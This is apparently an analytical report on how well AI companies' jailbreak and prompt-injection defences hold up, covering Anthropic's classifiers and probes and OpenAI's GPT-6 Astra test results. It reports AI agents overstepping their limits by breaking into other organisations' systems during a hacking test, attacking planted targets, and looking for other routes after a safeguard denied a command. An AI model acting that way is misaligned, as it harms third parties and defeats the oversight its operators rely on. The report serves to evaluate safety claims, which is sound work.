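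For the third system, Cunningham and colleagues used a different standard and reported that no jailbreak answered every question with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's. This is less reassuring, because an attack that gave 60% of the detail could still be dangerous. They add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

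Experts may therefore be able to find a universal jailbreak for the final system, even though its bounty results include none. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If such methods become widely available, the hours human testers need will be a less useful guide to how hard an attack is.

Anthropic also compared its checks on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks by testers whose work it had never used to train the classifiers. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks, slightly more than the small classifier. A probe that sent suspicious exchanges to this classifier did better than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

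These recorded results probably overstate somewhat how well the combined system works. The researchers chose how to weight the probe's and classifier's scores using the same exchanges they used to measure success, although equal weights worked almost as well. They also counted an attack as stopped if a check flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. Most importantly, the people who made the recorded attacks couldn't adapt to the new probe.

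All these results are Anthropic's own, and those for the final system apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer Claude models are more capable, and Anthropic has set some of their classifiers to block more requests. Greater capability could help an attacker disguise a request without making the answer worse, while stricter classifiers should make the attack harder. The Sonnet 4.5 figures can't show which effect is larger.

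### What the GPT-6 Astra figures measure

OpenAI's most prominent robustness figures for GPT-6 Astra measure only the model layer. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company's broader claim that Astra is much harder to jailbreak than earlier models also relies partly on outside tests.

According to the system card, half of the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed sets of test jailbreaks came from an automated attacker that the company had not used to produce training examples. For that half only, this reduces the risk that Astra had merely learned to recognise its trainers' attacks.

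OpenAI also tested Astra with automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, so even a small failure rate per attempt adds up. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which differed considerably from those in its training.

In OpenAI's own automated tests of prompt injection, which plant instructions in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore about 18 times lower, at 0.21% compared with 3.77%.

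Gray Swan's tests also favoured Astra, but by a smaller margin. The reported rates were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, with 15 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, these would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, a three- to fourfold difference. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and based its internal tests on the same approach. Gray Swan's attacks came from its own public contests, so they are probably a better guide to attacks that OpenAI didn't anticipate. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so its result is closer to a test of the whole system. But OpenAI's description mentions safeguards only for Astra, so part of Astra's advantage over Sol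 may come from the external checks instead of the model.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its full set of safeguards. During a test of hacking ability, its agents broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested its safeguards and said that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

To test whether Astra would behave the same way, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without the production safeguards, Sol attacked those targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed on these tasks, but OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets.

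The retrospective test of the external safeguards, like the checks of finished GPT-5 answers, can't show how an attacker would have responded to a block. An agent might have stopped, or it might have looked for another route, as Sol sometimes did after Auto-review denied a command.
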